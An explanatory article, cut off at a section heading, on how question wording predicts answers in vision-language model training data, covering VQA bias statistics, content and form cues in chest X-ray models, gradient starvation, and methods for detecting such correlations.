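# Spurious correlations between question wording and answers in vision-language model training data

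## What does it mean for a model to answer from the wording of a question?

A vision-language model is an artificial intelligence system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Its training data contains spurious correlations between question wording and answers when certain words in a question accompany certain answers so often that the model can answer correctly without using the image. A model that has learned such a correlation can score well on a test and still be useless on the next image, because it might give the same answer whatever the image shows.

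### Models, questions and training triples

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the simplest form of a common design with three parts. An encoder, a network already trained on images, turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A small projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, which learned from text alone, then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and generates an answer. Because it has already learned the statistics of a vast amount of text, it can produce a plausible answer without an image. The paper calls the answer given in that case "the prior".

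Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image. Kafle and Kanan (2016) point out in *Visual Question Answering*, a review of the early field, that the task includes many older computer vision problems. For example, "Are there any cats in the image?" is an object detection problem, "What color is the cat?" is an attribute recognition problem, and "How many cats are in the image?" is a counting problem.

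Models learn the task from triples of an image x, a question q and the correct answer a. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the correct answer in each triple. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log P(a | x, q) over all triples. LLaVA, a well-known open model with the three-part design, was trained this way in two stages, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). The first stage trained only the projector, on images with captions. The second trained the projector and part of the language model on a large collection of images with instructions and responses, many of which another language model, GPT-4, had written.

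### When the question predicts the answer

P(A | Q) is the probability of an answer A given the question Q but not the image. One can estimate it by counting how often each answer occurs among training questions that share some feature, such as their first three words.

A model's answer should depend partly on the wording of the question. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) distinguish between two things a question supplies, which are what to look for in the image and which answers are plausible. For example, a model has to use the words "What color is the plate?" to work out that the answer is a colour. The problem arises when it also chooses the specific colour from the words rather than from the image.

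The task requires a model to estimate P(A | Q, I), the probability of an answer A given the question Q and the image I. A wording shortcut is a learned rule that gives the answer from the words of the question when the task requires the image, so the model estimates something close to P(A | Q) instead. This undermines visual grounding, the dependence of an answer on the relevant content of the image. The correlation behind the shortcut is spurious, in the sense used here, if it holds in the training data but not where the model is used, so that P(A | Q) differs between the two. A rule that is harmless in one setting can therefore cause serious errors in another.

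The classic figures come from the first version of the VQA dataset, introduced in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) and built from 204,721 photographs. Paid online workers wrote three questions about each photograph, meant to stump a "smart robot", and ten other workers answered each question. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further or looking at the picture scored 87%. An answer got full marks if at least three of the ten workers gave it, so 87% need not be the share of questions on which most workers said yes. Answers to exact repeats of a question could be even more lopsided. Kafle and Kanan counted 73 instances of "What color are the trees?",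 and the majority answer was green in 70 of them.

Models of the time could answer many questions correctly from the wording alone. The best system that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues tested answered 57.75% of open-ended questions correctly on their development test set. A version that received only the question, without the image, answered 50.39% correctly.

Those numbers describe a dataset from 2015 and models far weaker than today's, and Goyal and colleagues soon released a rebalanced version of the data. But *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) cites several recent analyses in which modern vision-language models still rely heavily on what the text suggests. Newer tests also have some answers that are correct much more often than others. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that "2" is correct for over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial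 questions about videos.

In 2017, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues tested what happens when such a correlation stops holding. They reshuffled the VQA data so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between the training and test sets. For example, the most frequent answer after "What sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. They did not change the kinds of images. Every model they tried did much worse than on the original split, and the accuracy of the 2016 VQA competition winner fell from 60.97% to 34.39%. The reshuffling kept any pairing of question type and answer from appearing in both sets, which would seldom happen in ordinary use. The drop is therefore best read as the damage possible when the correlation breaks completely.

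### Why equal numbers of "yes" and "no" are not enough

In the 2015 data, 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions were "yes". Goyal and colleagues explained why a model could still answer from the wording even if more "no" questions were added to make the totals equal. Questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and questions beginning "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. The table uses those two percentages, treats every remaining answer as the opposite one, and uses invented counts that make the totals equal.

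| Question begins | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" | Total | P("yes" \| opening words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a clock" | 1,862 | 38 | 1,900 | 98% |
| "Is the man standing" | 1,488 | 3,312 | 4,800 | 31% |
| Both together | 3,350 | 3,350 | 6,700 | 50% |

A model that always answers "yes", or always answers "no", gets half of these questions right. A model that answers "yes" to everything about clocks and "no" to everything about standing men gets 1,862 + 3,312 = 5,174 right, or 77%, without using any images. The answers are perfectly balanced overall (P(A), bottom row), but they depend on the question (P(A | Q), the rows above), and a model can use that dependence as a shortcut.

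Answers have to be balanced within each kind of question, but there are many ways to sort questions into kinds, and data that are balanced under one sorting can be badly skewed under another. For example, a dataset might contain 200 questions about cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), of which 100 have the answer "yes" and 100 "no". These are balanced by finding, so the word "cardiomegaly" doesn't help predict the answer. But 100 of the questions might use formal clinical language, with 90 of those answered "no", while the other 100 use casual language, with 90 of those answered "yes". A model could then answer 90% of the questions correctly from their tone alone.

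### Content cues and form cues

The two ways of sorting in that example correspond to two kinds of wording shortcut. A content cue links an answer to what the question asks about, such as the name of a finding, while a form cue links an answer to how the question is phrased, such as formally or casually.

*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes an assistant for radiologists that answers "yes" to both "Is there a pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung) and "Can pleural effusion be identified?", whichever chest X-ray it receives. The mention of effusion is enough to produce the answer, which makes it a content cue. If most of the X-rays in a test show an effusion, the assistant will look accurate.

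Their assistant is a thought experiment, but other researchers have found the same behaviour in real models. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a model given no image tends to answer with the most common disease of the body part named in the question, such as pneumonia for a lung or osteoarthritis for a knee. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put yes/no questions to a medical language model that cannot take images. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. It scored 91.8% on a set of X-rays in which every finding was present, but 46.4% on another set, where "yes" was correct for 650 of 1,400 questions. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model in the same study that does take images, answered "yes" to every question, so even the name of the finding made no difference.

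The main example of the form cue is MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model from Google. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) showed the model one image and varied only the phrasing of the question, from "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" to "Does this show a big heart?". Formal phrasing pushed the model towards "no" and casual phrasing towards "yes". Some of their contrasting pairs, such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and "Big heart?", also differ in length and vocabulary, so attributing the effect to formality is the researchers' interpretation. The behaviour is what a form cue would produce, but experiments on a finished model cannot establish that its training data paired formal questions with "no".

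Work on text-only models can link this behavior to training data directly, because the researchers built the data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on facts in which each type of relation had its own sentence pattern. This correlation between grammar and subject matter is closely related to a form cue. For example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?" if it relies on the pattern. When the researchers swapped key words for their opposites, the instruction-tuned models still gave the trained answer in 90% to 93% of cases. Moving a fact into another subject's pattern cut accuracy from above 90% to between 40% and 51%. The pattern alone was not enough, however, since accuracy was 13% to 24% with random words in the same grammatical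 slots.

### What rewording reveals and what it hides

A paraphrase is a rewording that leaves the correct answer unchanged for every image. It changes the form of a question but keeps its content, so paraphrasing changes the answers of a model that relies on form cues but not those of a model that relies on content cues.

In the example of the 200 questions about cardiomegaly, a model that has learned to go by tone answers "no" to the formal question and "yes" to the casual one about the same X-ray. One of those answers must be wrong, and a user who asks both ways will notice. A model that has learned "effusion means yes" gives the same answer however the user phrases the question, and it is wrong about every patient without an effusion, so asking again only gives the user false reassurance. Flip rates, which measure how often answers change under paraphrase, can therefore expose a form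 cue such as tone, but a model that relies on a content cue such as "effusion" will look perfectly reliable. Detecting a content cue takes something like a blind test, in which the model receives the questions without the images.

Real cases don't always fit these definitions. A model may rely on the image when it is clear and be swayed by the wording when it isn't, so that a cue of either kind affects only some of its answers. Content and form are also harder to separate when a paraphrase changes the name of the finding. Sadanandan and Behzadan give the example of a model that answers "no" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", although the two terms mean the same thing to a clinician. If the model has learned to associate "no" with "pneumothorax" and "yes" with "collapsed lung", the paraphrase will flip its answer even though the shortcut is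 based on the finding being asked about.

### Wordings that a model has never met

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer when the training data contain no correlation between wording and answers. This can happen when phrasing coverage, the range of wordings the training data contain for the same question, is narrow. Suppose every training question about an enlarged heart reads "Is there cardiomegaly?", and the correct answer is "yes" for half the images and "no" for the other half. P(A | Q) is then 0.5 for each answer, so a model has to use the image to answer these questions well. But it has had no chance to learn that "Does this show a big heart?" means the same thing, and it may answer that question differently just because the wording is unfamiliar.

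A coverage gap and a form cue look alike in a model's answers, since both make the model contradict itself. A coverage gap occurs when the training data lacks a particular wording of a question, whereas a form cue occurs when the data includes the different wordings but each appears more often with one answer than with others.

saillab's *FlipLens*, a small chest X-ray model built for research, comes from an experiment that separates the two. Its model card, which AlphaNeural reproduces, describes training one architecture on three sets of phrasings: one with every available paraphrase, one with a single fixed phrasing, and one in which the formality of the question went with the answer. All three had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" for each finding, so the name of a finding could not serve as a content cue. The card cites the doctoral dissertation of Binesh Sadanandan, whose laboratory at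 the University of New Haven also produced the MedGemma example, and much of what anyone knows about form cues in vision-language models rests on that one group's work with yes/no questions about chest X-rays.

The distinction matters when repairing a dataset, because adding phrasings narrows a coverage gap but doesn't weaken a form cue if the new phrasings are paired with the same answers as the old ones. For example, adding another fifty casual ways to ask about an enlarged heart, all attached to images where the answer is "yes", would widen the coverage but leave the correlation as strong as before.

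## How do these correlations get into training data, and why do models learn them?

Correlations between wording and answers usually arise by accident, from the way people or programs wrote the questions. Models learn them because predicting the answer from the question's words is often easier than predicting it from the image.

### Where the correlations come from

The workers who wrote questions for the VQA dataset could see the image as they wrote. People mostly ask about things they can see, so the question "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" tends to accompany pictures of clock towers. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming bias and credit the observation to Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), whose *Yin and Yang* examined yes/no questions about clipart scenes.

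Visual priming can also favour "no". Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions beginning "Are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scored 98.18%. Many more images showed trees full of leaves, but people didn't ask about those. The researchers also built a predictor that gave the most common training answer for a question's first four words. It scored 75.11%, compared with 68.67% for always answering "yes". A neural network that received the whole question but no image scored 78.90%.

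Programs that generate questions from labels also introduce correlations, because some things are more common than others. Suppose a program takes 1,000 labelled chest X-rays, of which 300 show a pleural effusion and 20 show a pneumothorax, and asks about both findings on every image. The correct answer is "no" for 70% of the effusion questions and 98% of the pneumothorax questions, so a model that always answers "no" scores 84%. If the program asked only about the findings listed for each image, every answer would be "yes". In an extreme case, the library used for the clipart data had no rain and no open doors, so the answers to "Is it raining?" and "Is the door open?" were always "no". Benchmarks written from templates have similar regularities, such as VSI-Bench, where the answer to many counting questions is "2".

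Combining datasets with different base rates can create a correlation between question wording and answers. If one dataset uses formal questions to ask whether mostly healthy patients have a disease, and another uses casual questions to ask the same about mostly sick patients, formal wording will correlate with "no" in the merged data, even though neither dataset contains that correlation by itself.

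Some training data favour one answer whatever the question. LLaVA-665K is a public collection for instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to respond to requests. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) attribute a bias towards "yes" to the predominance of affirmative instructions in this collection. They drew on it to build a set of 30,000 examples with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers among the yes/no questions, and models trained on the new set were less biased towards "yes". This fits their explanation, but the improvement may also have come from a change in the training method, which used pairs of correct and subtly wrong responses to teach the model to prefer the correct one.

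### Multiple-choice questions written by a language model

When a language model writes multiple-choice questions, the correct option may differ from the wrong ones in ways that people don't notice. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), at the self-driving car company Zoox, describe a case in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*. Their questions asked which of four descriptions matched one road user's manoeuvre in a ten-second video of traffic seen from above. Google's Gemini 2.5 first turned the correct label into a sentence. Then, given the video, question and correct answer, it wrote three wrong options.

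As precautions, the researchers made each manoeuvre equally common, made the correct option equally likely to appear in any position, and inspected a sample of questions for giveaways such as length or jargon. They then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on the questions and tested it with the video blanked out. On questions that did not offer "agent not visible" as an option, it chose correctly 91.9% of the time, 66.9 percentage points above chance. It had scored 23.4% before fine-tuning, so it learned the cue from these questions. With the video, it scored 93.82% on the full test, which by itself would have looked like success.

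A blind test of models not trained on the questions would have revealed much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.14% without the video, 13 points above chance, and the larger Qwen2-VL-7B scored 29.56%. Kulgod and colleagues point out that the model that wrote the options was also the best at guessing the correct one, which suggests that some of the cues are specific to its style.

To fix this, they used correct answers from other videos as the wrong options, so that every option came from the same writing process. Blind accuracy after fine-tuning fell to 27.9%, or 2.9 points above chance. When the options included "agent not visible", the model now chose it almost every time, which is a sensible answer to a blank video. Accuracy with the video also fell, to 75.72%, but recovered to 92.09% when the researchers trained the whole model, including its image encoder, and removed the options from some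 of the training questions, most often early in training.

The experiment tested one small model on one task, and the team did not identify what distinguished the correct options from the wrong ones. They suggest Gemini's limited exposure to videos of this kind may have contributed. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a strong text shortcut from fine-tuning data that passed a reasonable inspection.

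Pairs of preferred and rejected responses can also contain spurious correlations. Wadhawan and colleagues counted the word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. The figure was 6 for their own dataset and between 30 and 97 for four earlier ones. Models trained on the earlier datasets learned to tell the two responses apart suspiciously early, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were relying on style or length.

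### What a model already knows from text

Some answers that ignore the image come from the language model's earlier training on text rather than from a correlation in the question data. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" when the banana in the picture is green. The model could do this even if its visual question answering data contained no bananas, because its language model had already been trained on a lot of text about them.

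Such knowledge is often useful. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Learning to See Before Seeing*) ran over 100 controlled experiments on what language models learn about the visual world from text alone. They found that this knowledge makes the models easier to adapt to images, and that text about reasoning or the visual world helps most with tasks centred on vision. Knowing that bananas are usually yellow can also guide a model when the picture is unclear, but this knowledge becomes a problem when the model relies on it instead of clear visual evidence.

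The distinction matters because rebalancing the questions can remove a correlation from a dataset but doesn't erase what a language model learned earlier. A blind test alone can't separate the two, since both let a model answer without the image. Testing the same model before and after training on the questions, as in the driving study, is more informative.

Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMERA*, tested 15 open models with questions about diagrams from Wikipedia to try to separate two shortcuts: "knowledge-recall", which relies on facts from pretraining, and "Clever-Hans", which relies on patterns in the questions and answer options. The second is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious signals. On average, the models correctly answered 80.6% of questions about what a diagram contained, but 85.7% to 87.7% of questions about relations,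 background knowledge and reasoning. Chi and colleagues infer that knowledge helped with these supposedly harder questions. But picking out one element of a crowded diagram may be harder than they assumed. The gap shrank to 0.6 to 3.4 points when the models received the diagrams' content as sentences.

The evidence for the Clever-Hans shortcut is more direct. Some models identified the contents of diagrams about as well without the diagram as with it, even though the team had tried to remove every question that could be answered from the text alone.

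### How a text cue slows learning from the image

A model that has both the words and the image can end up relying on the words because examples it already answers correctly and confidently have little effect on its parameters. Let the margin m be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The logistic function turns this margin into a probability, P("yes") = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The loss on each example is −log P(correct), where P(correct) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The slope of this loss with respect to m has size 1 − P(correct), which is close to zero when the model is confident and correct.

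Suppose the margin is the weighted sum of two signals, each +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The image signal is always right, and the text signal is right for 90% of examples. Both weights start at zero. Each example raises a weight by 1 − P(correct) if its signal is right and lowers it by the same amount if its signal is wrong.

At the start, P(correct) is 0.5 for every example, so the average push on the image weight is 0.5. Suppose the model learns the text cue first and gives 90% probability to whichever answer the text suggests. For the 90% of examples where the text is right, 1 − P(correct) is 0.1. For the other 10%, it is 0.9. The average push on the image weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, about a third of what it was. The average push on the text weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the model has finished fitting the cue.

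If a text cue matches the correct answer in a fraction c of the examples, the remaining gradient on the image weight is 2c(1 − c).

| Share of examples where the text cue is right | Push on the image weight once the model has fitted the cue | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 0.50 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.42 | 84% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

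Half of the remaining push comes from the exceptions, however rare they are. When a cue is right 99% of the time, the one exception in a hundred examples contributes as much as the other ninety-nine together. About 72% of random batches of 32 examples won't contain a single exception. When a cue is always right, there are no exceptions, and the push falls to zero as the model becomes more confident, because the text alone answers every training question.

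In this example, the image weight keeps growing as long as the cue is imperfect, so the model would learn to use the image with enough training. But training is finite, and Han and colleagues, for example, went through their instruction data only once.

The calculation also assumes that the model learns the text cue first, but the initial push on the text weight is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 on the image weight. One possible reason the model would still learn the text cue first is that the image signal is less reliable in practice. If the image signal the model extracts is right only 80% of the time, the initial push on its weight is 0.3, and this falls to about 0.11 once the model has fitted the 90% text cue (assuming the two signals make their errors independently). Another possible reason is that the text signal is easier to extract. The language model can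 already process the word "effusion", but it may have to learn which patterns in the converted image patches indicate fluid around a lung.

### Simple features and competing inputs

Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests this on artificial data with one simple feature and several complex ones. A feature is simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight-line pieces to use it. The researchers trained several kinds of network, then scrambled either the simple feature or all the complex ones. Scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling the complex ones had no effect, so the networks had relied entirely on the simple feature. They still did so when the researchers added additional complex features to the data.

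*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) extends the question to CLIP, a family of larger models trained to match images with captions. It notes that a preference for simple features generally helps models generalise but can also lead to shortcuts. Its experiments cover image classification, so they support the general tendency but don't test whether words are simpler than images for a vision-language model.

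The slowing of the image weight in the example above is a case of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a stronger feature can reduce both how fast the network learns a weaker one and how much it eventually learns about it.

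The theorem concerns two features that overlap in the training examples and have strengths s₁ > s₂. It states that strengthening the first feature weakens the network's response to the second at the end of training. Formally, dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, where z₂* is that final response. The proof assumes two classes, a penalty on large parameters, and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters. In an accompanying experiment with points on a plane, a slight shift of the data made the classes separable along the horizontal axis alone. The network then ignored the vertical axis, which it had used before the shift, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser changed this.

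Gradient starvation can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is equally predictive in training and in use, as *Gradient Starvation* points out.

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied a network that processes each type of input, or modality, such as text or images, separately and adds the results. They proved that when all parts start from random parameters, joint training can leave the network using only some of its modalities, even when each one is sometimes insufficient by itself. In an experiment on classifying products from pictures and text, the best network with a single type of input outperformed the one that received both. For some categories, such as "fabric", the image part of the joint network ended up with zero accuracy.

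In this theorem, the modality that prevails is whichever happens to fit the random starting parameters better, so text has no built-in advantage. A typical vision-language model instead starts from an already trained language model. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) notes that "modality imbalance" accordingly has two meanings. For jointly trained classifiers, it means that one modality outperforms the others, while for current vision-language models, it means relying too much on text in the input. The theorem makes it plausible that a model could neglect images, but whether large pretrained models do so needs separate evidence.

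### Evidence from large pretrained models

*Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (2026) cites a finding that gradients for language tokens in vision-language models are on average about ten times as large as those for vision tokens. (A token is a unit of input, such as a word fragment or an image patch.) This is consistent with training that favours text, but we can't tell from a gradient's size what the model learns from it. An image also has many tokens, so their small gradients could add up.

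Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, measured the effect of training more directly. During the instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they tracked how much the probability of the correct response y increased, first given the instruction x and the image v, and then given the instruction alone:

R = log [P_now(y | x, v) / P_before(y | x, v)]

B = log [P_now(y | x) / P_before(y | x)]

R and B rose almost identically. Chen and Li conclude that the improvement came from the text. Subtracting one equation from the other makes the result more precise:

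R − B = log [P_now(y | x, v) / P_now(y | x)] − log [P_before(y | x, v) / P_before(y | x)]

The terms on the right measure how much the image helps the model predict the response now and how much it helped before instruction tuning. If R and B are equal, the image helps as much as it did before, so tuning has not made the model depend more on the image or ignore it. Part of the shared increase may be harmless, since a model that learns the usual length and format of the responses will predict them better with or without an image.

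The results are more worrying for preference training, in which the model learns to favour one response over another. B rose faster than R for the preferred responses, so the image's contribution shrank. When Chen and Li penalised changes in the text-only probability during instruction tuning, most benchmark scores improved, usually slightly. This supports the view that ordinary training leaves some visual information unused.

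Pretraining itself may contribute to the imbalance. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, compares five models first trained on between zero and 800 billion tokens of text alone. Each model then received the same further training on 200 billion tokens, half text and half images, with its image-processing parameters starting from random values. The more text-only training a model had, the less active these parameters were and the less its text tokens attended to image tokens. The researchers call this "vision laziness".

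They also found that introducing images later led to worse performance on most visual tasks when total training was fixed at one trillion tokens. That comparison is harder to interpret because the models that started later also saw fewer image tokens, 100 billion instead of 500 billion in the most extreme case. The experiment with a fixed amount of image training avoids this problem, but it measures internal activity and attention rather than mistakes on questions with misleading wording.

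More text isn't harmful in itself, however. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on text and images together from the start. They held the amount of visual data fixed and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and performance improved in every category of visual question. The problem seems to come from training a model on text for a long time before adding any images, which is how developers build most models with the three-part design.

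### Asking the same question about two images

If a model learns a wording shortcut because the words predict the answer, removing that correlation should make it rely more on the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this with clipart scenes, which are easy to edit. They asked workers to change each scene as little as possible so that the answer to its question switched between "yes" and "no". On the balanced test, a model scored 68.08% when trained on the original questions and 74.65% when trained on a balanced set of similar size. The difference was much larger for the share of pairs in which the model answered correctly about both scenes, which was 9.84% with the original training set and 34.73% with the balanced one.

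Goyal and colleagues extended the method to photographs and all kinds of questions, producing VQA v2, the second version of the VQA dataset. Workers couldn't edit the photographs, so they received a question, its original image and answer, and the 24 most similar images according to an image-recognition network. They had to choose an image for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" requires an image with a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question for the chosen image.

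Both images in a complete pair come with exactly the same question, so the pair is balanced whether questions are sorted by subject, opening words, tone or any other feature of their wording. This avoids the problem with the cardiomegaly questions, which were balanced by finding but not by formality. However, the pairs add images but no new wordings, so they don't improve phrasing coverage.

Workers could not pair 22% of the questions with a suitable new image, often because the object was small or the alternative answer was rare, as with bananas that aren't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer was the same for the new image as for the old one. A question's wording therefore still partly predicts its answer, although answers within each question type became considerably more varied.

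The researchers then compared models trained and tested on the two versions. These included MCB (Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling), which won the 2016 VQA competition, and a language-only model, which received no images.

| Training data | Test data | MCB | Language-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 60.36% | 48.21% |
| Original | Balanced | 54.22% | 41.40% |
| Balanced, similar size to original | Balanced | 56.08% | 41.47% |
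| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 59.14% | 43.01% |

When the models trained on the original data were tested on the balanced data, the language-only model's accuracy fell by 6.81 points and MCB's fell by 6.14. The language-only model never received the images, so its drop must come from the changed relationship between questions and answers. MCB's similar drop suggests that it had also relied on that relationship. Its accuracy fell most on yes/no questions, from 81.20% to 70.40%.

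MCB still used the images, however. It outperformed the language-only model by 12.15 points on the original test and by 12.82 on the balanced one, so the images helped it about as much on both. MCB may also have scored lower on the balanced test because the new images closely resemble the old ones, and telling them apart can require details that a model of that time would miss even if it had never learned a shortcut.

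Only part of the drop can be attributed to the original training data. Training MCB on a similar amount of balanced data raised its score on the balanced test by only 1.86 points, about 30% of the loss. The remaining 4.28 points reflect the balanced test itself, which has harder images and makes guessing from the question less effective. The further rise to 59.14% came with almost twice as much training data, so it can't be attributed to balancing alone.

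Comparing answers within pairs gives clearer evidence that the training data affected how models used images. HieCoAtt, another model in the study, gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs after training on the original data, and in 49.4% after training on the balanced data. The share of pairs with both questions answered correctly rose from 13.5% to 17.7%. Balanced training made the model more responsive to differences between images, but it still missed most of them.

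The experiment cannot distinguish content cues from form cues, because the two questions in each pair have the same subject and phrasing. A model that learned to answer "yes" to any question about clocks would fail on one image of each pair, and so would a model that learned to answer "yes" to any casually phrased question.

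## How can the correlations be found in a dataset?

The easiest way to look for correlations between wording and answers is to count the answers that accompany each word. The most thorough way is to train a model on the questions without their images and test how well it predicts the answers to questions it wasn't trained on. Both methods can miss cues and flag harmless patterns.

### Counting answers

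A first check is to sort the questions into types by their opening words and use entropy to measure how evenly the answers are spread within each type. If the M different answers within a type have shares p₁ to p_M, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when every answer is the same and log₂ M when all M answers are equally common, so dividing by log₂ M gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) called a type imbalanced if its normalised entropy was below 0.9, which for a yes/no type means that more than about 68% of the questions share an answer. By this standard, 52 of the 65 question types in VQA v2 were imbalanced, even though Goyal and colleagues had already paired its images to vary the answers.

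Entropy takes no account of a group's size. Three "yes" answers out of four give the same value as 300 out of 400, although the first could easily be chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a test that does depend on size. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word, should carry information about the correct label. If "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, each word should then accompany "yes" half of the time. The test statistic is

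z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of questions containing the word, p̂ is the share of them for which "yes" is correct, and p₀ is the share one would expect without a correlation.

Suppose the word "evidence" occurs in 200 questions and the answer to 150 of them is "yes". The z-score against an even split is (0.75 − 0.5)/√(0.25/200), or about 7.1. A 75/25 split has an entropy of 0.81 bits and an even split has 1 bit, so the word gives about 0.19 bits of information about the answer.

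A researcher who tests every word needs a strict threshold. At a significance level of 1%, testing 28,000 words with no real correlations would still produce about 280 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold for z from 2.3 to about 5.0. Gardner and colleagues applied it to the 28,000 words of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table applies the same threshold to three invented words in a yes/no dataset.

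| Questions containing the word | Answer "yes" | z | Information about the answer | Above 5.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 3.2 | 1.00 bits | No |
| 200 | 150 (75%) | 7.1 | 0.19 bits | Yes |
| 10,000 | 5,300 (53%) | 6.0 | 0.003 bits | Yes |

Ranking words by how strongly they predict an answer would put the rare word first and the common one last. In SNLI, the z-test picked out common words with slight biases, such as "for", "to", "there" and "near". To see whether such biases affect models, the researchers gave a trained model single words as input. On average, the model gave a class 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest z for that class than for the 50 with the lowest. A single word is an unnatural input, so the effect within a full sentence may differ.

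Larger datasets seem to contain more of these correlations because the test can detect smaller biases when a word occurs more often. Suppose the people writing a dataset reject a fraction r of the examples in which a certain word would accompany the answer "no". The share of "yes" among the remaining examples with that word is then 1/(2 − r), or 52.6% if r is 10%. On average, a word with this bias crosses the corrected threshold after about 8,900 occurrences. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias.

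The result depends on the choice of p₀. If 58.83% of all answers are "yes", as among the yes/no questions in the 2015 VQA data, that share is the natural choice for p₀. The z for 150 out of 200 then drops to 4.6, just below the threshold. The formula also assumes independent examples, so ten questions about one patient's X-rays count for more than they should.

A correlation with a high z may be harmless. Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because understanding language requires combining words. That standard is too strict for open-ended visual questions, since "What color" should make colours more likely answers. It suits yes/no questions better, but even there a disease's name may be correlated with "no" because the disease is rare in the clinic as well as in the data.

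### Mining for combinations of words

Testing words one at a time misses cues that depend on several words together. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training set for such combinations. For each example, they recorded the words in the question, the objects that a detection network found in the image, and the answer. An algorithm then listed the combinations that occurred about eight times or more. Each combination that includes an answer gives a rule for predicting that answer from the other items, such as {what, color, is, snow} → white.

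A rule's support is the number of examples that match it, and its confidence is the share of those for which its answer is correct. The researchers discarded rules with a confidence below 30% and kept only the best answer for each combination. They dropped a longer rule when a shorter one gave the same answer with higher confidence. The snow rule matched 95 training questions and was right for about 91% of them. It was right for 96% of 92 questions in the validation set, which the researchers had not used to find the rules. It failed, for example, on a question about a snow suit, which was pink.

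The search produced about 1.12 million rules, many of them overlapping. About 50,000 used words alone, while about a million combined words with objects in the image. For example, the words "what" and "sport" together with a racket predicted "tennis" with 98% confidence. Methods that analyze only the questions can't find rules that combine words with objects.

Dancette and colleagues then collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gave the wrong answer. A model trained on questions alone scored 44.12% on the whole validation set but 11.59% on these, so the rules covered much of what it had learned. UpDown, which also received the images, fell from 63.52% to 33.91%. The researchers take this drop as evidence that UpDown used the shortcuts too, although questions with unusual answers may be harder for other reasons.

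Rule mining produces rules that people can read. But the rules ignore word order, and a rule supported by only eight examples may be a coincidence, so it needs to be checked on other data.

### Training a classifier on the questions alone

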